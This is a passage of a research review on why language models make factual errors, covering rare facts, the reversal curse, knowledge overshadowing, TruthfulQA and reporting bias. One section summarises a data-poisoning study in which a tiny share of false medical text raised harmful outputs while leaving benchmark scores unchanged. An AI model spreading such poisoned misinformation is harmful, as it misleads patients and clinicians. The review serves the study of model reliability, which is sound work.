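Rare facts may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using questions that five people had answered while looking at the relevant Wikipedia text. People agreed most on the questions with the fewest supporting documents. GPT-Neo, another family of open models, showed a similar pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reports nearly perfect scores when models can use tools. Rare facts are therefore no harder to find in a text that contains them. They could still be harder to memorise, for example if the tokenizer splits an unusual name into many tokens.

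Rare and common facts also differ in their sources. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on rare facts partly because frontier models increasingly agree on common ones. It notes that the evidence for a rare fact is often spread over several documents that may give different accounts. Counting documents doesn't capture these disagreements. Common facts also tend to appear in more varied wording, so a correlation can't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of the number of documents.

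To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus. They grouped quiz questions by their number of supporting documents (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on) and picked 100 from each group. They then deleted every document that supported those questions and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many supporting documents. On questions with few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference.

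The result is good evidence that models get common facts right because of the documents that mention them. It provides little information about rare facts, because the original model seldom answered those correctly. The experiment removed all the documents supporting a fact at once, so it can't show how much each extra document helps. The deletions also removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of its errors.

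### Why one mention is often not enough

Invented facts avoid most of these problems, since researchers can control how often each one appears and how it is worded. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars, into the pretraining of the open model OLMo. Each time a passage appeared, the model gave its key phrases a higher probability, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. When a passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, the gains accumulated.

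Chang and colleagues suggest that models may do poorly on rare facts because the gain from one appearance fades before the fact appears again, so the gains can't add up. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each appearance than one with 1 billion, but training on more text did not increase the gain per appearance. This fits Li's finding that recall of rare facts depends mainly on model size.

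The wording of the repetitions matters as well as their number. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model also forgot the repeated passage faster, and the two methods had similar results by the end of the experiment.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, one per person, then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could reproduce the biographies but answered almost none of the questions correctly, and neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. Such a model would correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail to say which city Lincoln was born in.

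Accuracy improved greatly when the training text included several biographies of each person, with different wording or sentence order. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved accuracy for the others. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining helped too. With one biography per person, a model trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who had no questions in the training data. A single wording can therefore be enough if the model has learned from other examples how biographies relate to questions. Web text contains both varied wording and questions with answers, so real models should do better than those in the basic experiment. But ten copies of one web page are likely to be less useful than ten independent descriptions, although both add ten to a document count.

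### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which training sentences state a fact also limits which questions a model can answer. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the question followed the order of the training sentences, as in "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", the model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences instead began with the name and the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. The varied wordings didn't help because they all kept the original order.

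Models don't have this difficulty when the sentence is in the prompt. If a prompt states that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", a model such as GPT-4 can answer both who composed "Abyssal Melodies" and what Hawthorne composed.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar effect with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked it for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They suspect that web text rarely puts the parent first, but they couldn't check GPT-4's training data. The number of documents that mention both Cruise and Pfeiffer is the same for both questions, so counting those documents would not predict the difference.

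More text alone doesn't solve the reversal curse, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Most facts are rare even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so many will appear in only one order. Training on a second copy of the text, with the word order reversed but names left intact, greatly improved answers to reverse questions. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

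Reversing a question has less effect on recent models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when they reversed it. Thinking reduced the difference from nine points to two. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, and the paper concludes that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. That may be true of Wikipedia facts, but other web pages may state those facts in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of their invented facts, and their models seem not to have formed the reverse link at all.

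### When models start to guess confidently

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that small models trained on biographies of invented people learned in three phases. The models first quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people were born in each city. Their performance then plateaued for a long time while they developed the internal connections needed to look up a person by name. They began to learn which facts belonged to which person only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, so it lasted longer when each person appeared less often.

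Uneven data shortened this period because the models could develop the connections from the people who appeared most often, but they then learned about the rarer people more slowly. In one run, 8,000 people were each eight times as likely to appear as any of the other 120,000. The model predicted the facts about the frequent group confidently and correctly, but was right only about half the time about the rest. The biographies were otherwise alike, so frequency caused the difference.

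Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Early on, the models gave each possible answer a probability that roughly matched its share of the population, which is the best possible prediction without information about the person. When the models began to learn facts about the people in the training text, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in it.

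As in the Lincoln and Grant example, misplaced confidence gives a higher loss than matching the frequencies. But some people never appear in the training text, so training doesn't directly penalise confident guesses about them.

These models had only 44 million parameters and trained only on biographies, so the timing may differ in a large model trained on web text. The models were also less confident on average about people absent from their training data than about people they had learned about, so their probabilities partly indicated which answers were guesses.

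## Why do common associations override the details of a prompt?

A model can give an unsupported answer even when the prompt contains enough information to reject it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. Kim is famous and lives in North Korea, but he is a politician. The word "singer" was enough to rule him out, even if the model didn't know of any North Korean singers.

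### Weighing the possible readings of a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to describe such errors. It supposes that a hidden concept shapes each training document. The concept behind a short biography, for instance, makes a nationality likely after a name and an occupation likely after a nationality. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer the concept from the words so far. Its answer to a prompt then combines the answers it would give under each concept, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. This is the same sum as in Cole and colleagues' formula for unclear questions, with concepts in place of readings. Here, however, the prompt includes a detail that should decide between the concepts, so an error can come from giving that detail too little weight.

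Suppose a description fits two physicists, and the training text makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the more famous one before the model considers any details. The prompt then adds a clue that is 20 times as likely to appear in a description of the other physicist, who is the right answer. Multiplying the odds gives 20 to 9 in favour of the less famous physicist. If the model treats the clue as only 3 times as likely for that physicist, the odds are still 9 to 3 in favour of the famous one.

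| Weight the model gives the clue | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (ignores it) | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 69% |

Favouring the common reading is sometimes right. If the clue really favoured another answer by only 3 to 1, the famous physicist would be the better guess. But some details, such as "never won the Nobel Prize", rule out any prizewinner, so they should outweigh any prior.

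Xie and colleagues wanted to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Each example multiplies the odds of the right reading. If each favours it by 3 to 1 and the prior odds are 9 to 1 against it, two examples make the odds even, and a third makes them 3 to 1 in its favour. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the most probable answer becomes the right one whatever the prior, as long as the examples distinguish the readings clearly enough to make up for the prompt's unnatural form. The form is unnatural because ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

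A question with a single clue has no such accumulation, so the theorem doesn't show that the clue will outweigh the prior. The theorem also assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly. Such a model would weight every clue correctly according to that text, so the theory needs another cause to explain why a real model gives a clue too little weight. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that the theory also leaves unexplained how a model acquires its hidden concepts from the training text and how the examples in a prompt pick out the relevant one. Researchers still use the account. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it both to examples in prompts and to direct changes to a model's internal activity.

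### Familiar statements and frequent words

Some of the earlier evidence that models neglect the prompt comes from *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023). They gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" implies "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse doesn't follow. The correct answer depends only on the two sentences, not on outside knowledge about New Zealand.

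McKenna and colleagues then replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one. One pair became "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The second sentence is true but doesn't follow from the first. They also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown. Models were about twice as likely to wrongly label the second sentence as following from the first if they had labelled it true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because they take the "true" label as a sign that the model's training text attests the statement. In a manual check, the second sentence did follow from the first by chance in 9.6% of the random pairs, which seems too few to explain the doubling.

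The models were asked whether a conclusion follows, but they seem to have partly answered the more familiar question of whether it is true. Telling them to ignore what they already knew made little difference.

The names in a sentence seem to trigger a model's memory. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in valid pairs with other real ones, which left the logic unchanged. For example, "India exports tons of rice" might become "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid pairs with their original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worst with common names.

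McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that depends on how common the verb phrases are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one, as "sprint" implies "run". A model can therefore often be right by answering yes whenever the first phrase is rarer. To keep models from recalling familiar statements, the researchers replaced all names with labels such as "location X". On random pairs, where the answer should be no, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer yes when the first phrase was rarer. The researchers took the frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books because the models' training text was private or too large to search.

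Ordinary test scores can hide these biases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where attestation bias led to the right answer and 10.8 where it led to the wrong one. LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training, so their bias must come from pretraining.

Kang and Choi (2023) described a related tendency called co-occurrence bias, in which a model favors a word that often appears alongside the subject over the correct answer. For example, such a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often appear together. Zhang and colleagues count this work among the studies suggesting that models can get trapped in common patterns.

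Later studies partly support these findings. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) tested six models on reasoning problems, using two prompting methods for each. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and method showed a statistically significant bias towards the name "Linda", which appears often in classic literature. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024), models had to recall the identification codes of scientific concepts. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give codes that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not.

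### Knowledge overshadowing

None of these studies controlled how often a model had seen each association. Zhang and colleagues did so by building their own training text. They were studying what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which a more common fact suppresses a less common one that shares its wording. They illustrate the design with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", which both start with "Happy" but have different last words, determined by "New" or "Groundhog". A model shows overshadowing if it completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

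They measure it with the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

RR is how often the model correctly gives the common answer to the common prompt. HR is how often it wrongly gives that answer to the rarer prompt. If a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 80% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 20% of the time, R is HR divided by RR, or 0.25. Dividing by RR accounts for the possibility that the model hasn't fully learned the common phrase either.

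Zhang and colleagues varied three quantities, one at a time:

- The popularity ratio P is the number of training sentences with the common fact divided by the number with the rarer one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- The relative length L is the number of tokens in the rarer prompt divided by the number that distinguish it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" is distinctive, so they give its L as 7. L ranged from 1 to 100.
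- The model size S ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

They report training the models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so that earlier knowledge couldn't affect the result. The corpus was very small, though the paper gives its size as both 1.96 million and 19.6 million tokens. In each case, R rose linearly with the logarithm of the quantity. For popularity, the formula is R = α log(P / P_c), where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data.

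Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.2 at 5 to 1 and 0.3 at 10 to 1, the formula would predict 0.4 at 20 to 1. It would also predict 1.0 at 1,280 to 1 and higher values beyond that. R can't exceed 1.0 for a model that has fully learned the common fact, so the fit can only hold over a limited range.

The ratio may matter because of its effect on the training loss. Suppose a model ignores the distinctive words and gives the two answers probabilities equal to their shares of the training sentences. At a ratio of 2 to 1, its average loss on the answer is about 0.64, and learning to use the distinctive words would remove nearly all of it. At 100 to 1, the average loss is only about 0.06, so learning to use those words would reduce the loss much less, and training pushes the model toward it more weakly. This would explain why models give a clue too little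 weight, but the experiments don't test it separately.

In a different theoretical argument, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common facts. This limit falls as those facts become more popular or as the shared wording gets longer. They attribute the errors on rarer facts to this better generalisation, but the limit doesn't cover the rarer facts, so it doesn't prove the law.

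The law did make useful predictions outside the random-token data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts about times, places and other subjects. On average, the rates the law predicted were off by 8.0% of the observed rate. In one set, five statements about different events had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". Models trained on such sets tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event.

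There is much less evidence from real web text. Zhang and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-7B prompts with two conditions, counted matching mentions in its training corpus, Dolma, and reported five examples. In one, the model's list of outstanding female AI scientists included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The corpus count for that prompt was 431 mentions for men and none for women. With a count of zero, missing knowledge could also explain the error, but the list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman who works on AI, so the count probably missed some relevant text. Five selected examples are enough to show that such errors occur, but not how the error rate changes with frequency.

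### Recovering the neglected detail

If a common association suppresses the right answer, reducing the association's influence should bring that answer back. Zhang and colleagues tested this with CoDA, a decoding method that requires no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find the neglected detail, then favours answers whose probability depends on that detail.

When asked "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?", Alibaba's Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio", a Canadian. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives Bengio a probability of 0.50 and an African researcher 0.20, and that removing the word "African" from the prompt changes these to 0.60 and 0.02. The method divides each candidate's probability with the word by its probability without it. This gives about 0.8 for Bengio and 10 for the African researcher, so the method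 chooses the African researcher. To avoid choosing very unlikely words, it considers only candidates with at least 1% of the leading candidate's probability.

The gains were large on tests designed to create this conflict. In one, the model has to write a proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts", and Llama-2-7B-chat improved from 28.8% to 41.9%. Another test, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a supporting passage with a different name and counts only the new name as correct. The same model improved from 8.5% to 26.8% on this test, so it still failed on nearly three-quarters of the questions. On Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test, Mistral-7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests rose or fell by only about two points.

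These results suggest that the right answer was often among the model's candidates. They are weaker evidence that frequency in the training data caused the errors, because CoDA should help whenever a model gives a detail too little weight, whatever the reason. The proverb and passage tests also don't vary how often the model saw anything in training.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

Surprisingly, R rises with model size under this law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so absorb rare facts into common patterns. If this applied to current models, making them larger would make these errors worse.

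There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to web text. A distinctive token in random text has no meaning that the model could learn elsewhere, whereas the word "singer" appears in many other sentences on the web, and a larger model can use what it learned from them to reject Kim Jong Un. Larger models also recall more rare facts, as Li found. The models came from several families, including Pythia, Mistral and Llama, so differences in design may account for part of the apparent effect of size.

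Zhang and colleagues give a few examples from much larger models. When a short prompt placed a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that the cat would be alive when the box opened. When a longer prompt described the whole apparatus, it gave 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that starts out alive. This fits the claim about relative length, but one example can't show a trend across model sizes.

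Other evidence is mixed. Both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 showed a strong bias in the tests on the name "Linda", so greater size didn't remove it. In the test on identification codes, the better-performing models leaned less towards common answers. To settle the question, researchers would need models that differ only in size and are trained on ordinary text with known frequencies.

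### Errors on facts that a model can state

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current types of model. It examines whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacked the relevant fact or failed to use it. The test set, TRAPQA, has one part about scientists and one about everyday decisions, and the models could not search the web.

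To build the first part, Hu and colleagues selected the most similar pairs from the profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both people, followed by a statement that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Edward Witten, the correct answer, and Albert Einstein.

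In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both correctly but chooses Einstein in the main question apparently contains the facts but fails to apply them. They also tested the main question with both profiles in the prompt. The table shows the share of wrong answers over 2,925 questions, where random choice would give 50%.

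| Model | Thinking | Names only | Names only, both facts answered correctly | Profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
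| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |

Gemini's rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions. More thinking greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek but did little for GPT-5.2 and nothing for Gemini.

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors occurred on questions for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, since a model that guesses yes or no at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Luck can't explain much of Gemini's result, since it answered both correctly for about 97% of the pairs and still made most of its errors on those pairs.

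Hu and colleagues also report that models got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. This figure understates how often the models lacked both facts, because one fact in each pair calls for "yes" and the other for "no". A model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure therefore gets exactly one right without having learned either.

Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, but models often ignored the passages in NQ-Swap. One likely reason is that the profiles agreed with what the models had learned, whereas the altered passages contradicted it.

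Asking again seldom reveals these errors because the model can repeat the same wrong answer, as with common misconceptions. Hu and colleagues tested several detection methods on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Does frequency explain the errors on TRAPQA?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by extending the account of hidden readings. They propose that a prompt brings up cues, each linked to a task, and that the model gives more weight to combinations common in pretraining. Under their theorem, a sufficiently common shortcut will be more probable than the correct answer, even if the prompt contains evidence against it.

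Hu and colleagues' theorem relies on the strong assumption that, once the prompt has introduced the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't shift the weight between them. In the earlier example with two physicists, the clue would have a weight of 1 to 1, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1 for the famous one. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail, but doesn't prove that models do ignore it.

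They also give a less restrictive version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each reading by up to a factor B. The shortcut still wins if its prior odds are greater than B². With B equal to 2, the prompt can shift the odds by at most 4 to 1, which can't overcome prior odds of 9 to 1. A clue worth 20 to 1 requires B to be at least about 4.5, and the result then no longer guarantees that the shortcut wins. Whether real models fall within these limits depends on frequencies and weights that Hu and colleagues say they couldn't observe.

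Hu and colleagues' data are evidence against the simplest explanation, that models just prefer famous people. They scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Claude with low thinking, for instance, was wrong on 17.4% of them and 34.2% of the others.

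Hu and colleagues suggest that the relevant associations are narrower, such as one between a scientist and a particular award or university. Another possibility is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. In every setting where models answered only one of the two factual questions correctly, they made more errors if they had missed the fact that excluded the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had an error rate of 46% when it missed that fact and 32% when it missed the other one. Better knowledge of famous people may explain why fame helped here, while common names made the task harder for models in McKenna and colleagues' experiment. The scientist questions require facts about the people, whereas the earlier sentence pairs required models to disregard such facts. But better knowledge can't explain the errors that models made with both facts available.

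### Everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer

The scientist questions require the model to recall a fact, but the prompts in the other part of TRAPQA contain everything needed to answer except common sense. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed.

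The 500 questions cover similar situations. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. DeepSeek's model, run without thinking, was wrong on 182 questions (36.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 81 (16.2%), GPT-5.2 on 44 (8.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18 (3.6%). For 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models was wrong. Failures were most common where someone had to test equipment in operation.

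These errors can't come from a missing biographical fact, so they are good evidence that models sometimes neglect a decisive detail. They are weaker evidence about the role of training text, because Hu and colleagues used a survey of which words people associate with each other to help choose the tempting answers, and had no count of how often those associations appear in the models' training data.

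The error rates also apply only to questions that Hu and colleagues designed as traps. They removed any question in which the tempting answer was implausible or the constraint was too explicit. A few of the intended answers are debatable. One question is how to tell a lighting operator, who is running cues during a live performance, that a spare cable is under the console. The intended answer is to send a message over the headset or chat, but some stage crews might prefer a tap on the shoulder.

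## What do errors, gaps and confident wording in web text teach a model?

The errors described so far can occur even when every training document is true. Web text also contains falsehoods and omits much of what people know, and its writers seldom say when they are unsure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict that text as written.

### Imitative falsehoods

A model can make a false statement because it has learned its training text poorly. For example, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report in *TruthfulQA* that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. But GPT-3 also repeated a false claim that is common in web text, that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer with a high probability under the distribution of the training text. A larger model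 fits that distribution better, so it should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but repeat more superstitions.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The researchers tested some questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437, and they wrote another 380 without this check. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualifies. The best model result was 58% truthful answers, from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

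The largest models were generally the least truthful. The table shows GPT-3's results with the default prompt. An answer is informative if it gives relevant information.

| Parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

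The last column accounts for the whole decline. The smallest model replied to the mirror question that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Larger models addressed the questions more often and were usually wrong when they did. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness mainly increased the share of true but uninformative answers. It raised the largest model from 20% to 58% truthful, but only from 18% to 21% truthful and informative.

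Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where vagueness earns no credit, so vague answers can't fully explain their lower scores. On that version, a model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than one from the same family with 125 million.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the style of the questions caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the changed questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. A second family of models, which the researchers had not used to select questions, also became less truthful as they got larger. These results are good evidence that the misconceptions themselves caused many of the errors, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't include a count of how often each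 false answer appears in the training text.

### Do larger models still do worse?

By the time Lin and colleagues added newer models to their paper, the trend of larger models scoring worse had begun to reverse. Multiple-choice scores rose slowly with size among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind had filtered its training text more heavily for scientific sources, OpenAI had trained its model on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if its prompt asked for honesty. Without that training, Anthropic's model still got worse with size.

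In 2025 the test's creators reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that larger models now seem to score higher, even among base models. They were unsure whether this also holds when models write their own answers. Base models did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for part of the improvement.

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared the benchmark scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, small models became less truthful as they improved at HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, while larger models improved on both. The switch came at about 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another. Families trained on curated data, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no decline in truthfulness at any size. This fits the idea that false web text causes the decline, but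 the families also differ in design and training. The work is also a single-author preprint, and GPT-3 doesn't fit the pattern well, since its truthfulness was still falling between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

The reversal may have occurred because the web contains corrections as well as misconceptions. A small model may learn only that people associate broken mirrors with bad luck, while a larger one can also learn that people giving factual answers call this a superstition. Another possible reason is that newer models have seen the test, which has been public since 2021.

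High scores can also come from shortcuts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The test's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the old version much.

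A model could still improve its score on the new version by learning to deny things. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The number of negative words was the most useful feature. Many of the questions ask about misconceptions, so the true answer often begins with "No".

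Newer tests suggest that models still imitate errors in web text where corrections are scarce. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and language models on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time, and people 36.2%. The models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives, such as that they have no empathy. GPT-4, an old model by 2026, was the best model tested, with 41.6% of its responses incorrect. Imitation would produce this pattern, but the study didn't trace any answer to training text.

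### How little false text is enough?

A corpus that is almost entirely accurate can still mislead a model on a particular subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical statements to a popular training dataset, so they knew how much false text each model had seen. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, harmful responses increased by 4.8%. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

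False statements that make up a tiny share of a corpus can make up a large share of its text about one subject, and it is this second share that affects a model's answers on that subject. Suppose, as an invented example, that one part in 10,000 of a corpus is about a certain drug. False statements about the drug amounting to one part in 100,000 of the corpus would then make up a tenth of the text about it. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text would repeat them about a tenth of the time.

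Because the researchers controlled the false text, this experiment provides causal evidence, which TruthfulQA does not. But they chose the falsehoods and concentrated them on medical subjects, and the prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses. Misconceptions on the ordinary web are more scattered, and other pages often contradict them. The increase therefore can't be used to estimate how many of a chatbot's everyday errors come from false text.

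### What people leave out

Text can also mislead even when every statement in it is true, because people choose what to write about. They tend to record what is unusual or important and omit what everyone knows, which researchers call reporting bias. Suppose one patient in 1,000 gets a rash from a drug, and patients with a rash are 200 times as likely to post about the drug online. About 17% of the posts would come from patients with a rash. A model that learned the rash rate from those posts would be well calibrated to its training text but would overestimate the true rate by a factor of more than 160.

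People rarely state obvious facts in writing. Few people who write about car washes mention that the car has to be there, but many write that short distances are good for walking. This may partly explain why models got some of Hu and colleagues' everyday questions wrong, though they did not measure what the training text omits.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* suggests that text also can't replace the evidence against myths that people get from a close relationship with an autistic person. About a fifth of the human participants had such a relationship. This could reasonably explain why people did better on questions about empathy and social life, though the reported averages don't separate those participants from the rest.

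Web text can also overrepresent outdated facts. When an official leaves office after ten years, the web contains ten years of pages that name her and almost none that name her successor. Even after the successor appears in the training text, the older name may be far more common. Many pages also use words such as "current" without a date, so the model has little evidence of which page is newer. Adding newer pages to the training text helps only gradually, unless developers give recent pages more weight or the prompt supplies the date and the new fact.

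*Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends truthfulness tests beyond English, found that models handled questions about universal knowledge better across languages than questions whose answers depend on time or context. Outdated text and thin regional coverage could each explain this result, which doesn't separate their effects. Models may struggle with a question about a local custom because few pages describe it, or with one about a recent election because too many pages describe the previous election.

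Coverage is uneven even within one subject and language. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public training corpus. Their supplement reports that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, while names of specific medications were among the rarest. Most of the matches came from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research. A model trained on this corpus would therefore have much more text to support general statements about high blood pressure than details of an uncommon drug that treats it.

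A model can favor a culture that its training data covers heavily over one that it covers thinly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite research in which models responded to Arabic prompts with Western foods, drinks and names, such as ravioli, whiskey and Roseanne. The models had presumably been trained on some text about Arab food, but the Western associations were stronger. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, where the detail the models neglected was the language of the prompt.

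### Where does the confident tone come from?

People who don't know an answer usually write nothing. If 1,000 people see a question on a forum and only ten know the answer, the page may contain ten answers and no record of the other 990 people. Encyclopedias and textbooks also state facts plainly and leave out what their writers couldn't find. A model trained on such pages learns to answer whether or not it has the information.

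The TruthfulQA results support this account, because the largest version of GPT-3 answered nearly every question without any post-training or human ratings of its responses. It gave informative answers to 97.6% of the questions with the default prompt, which consists of trivia questions, and to 94.0% with an empty prompt. Informative answers can still contain a hedge, so these figures measure how often the model answered, not how confident it sounded.

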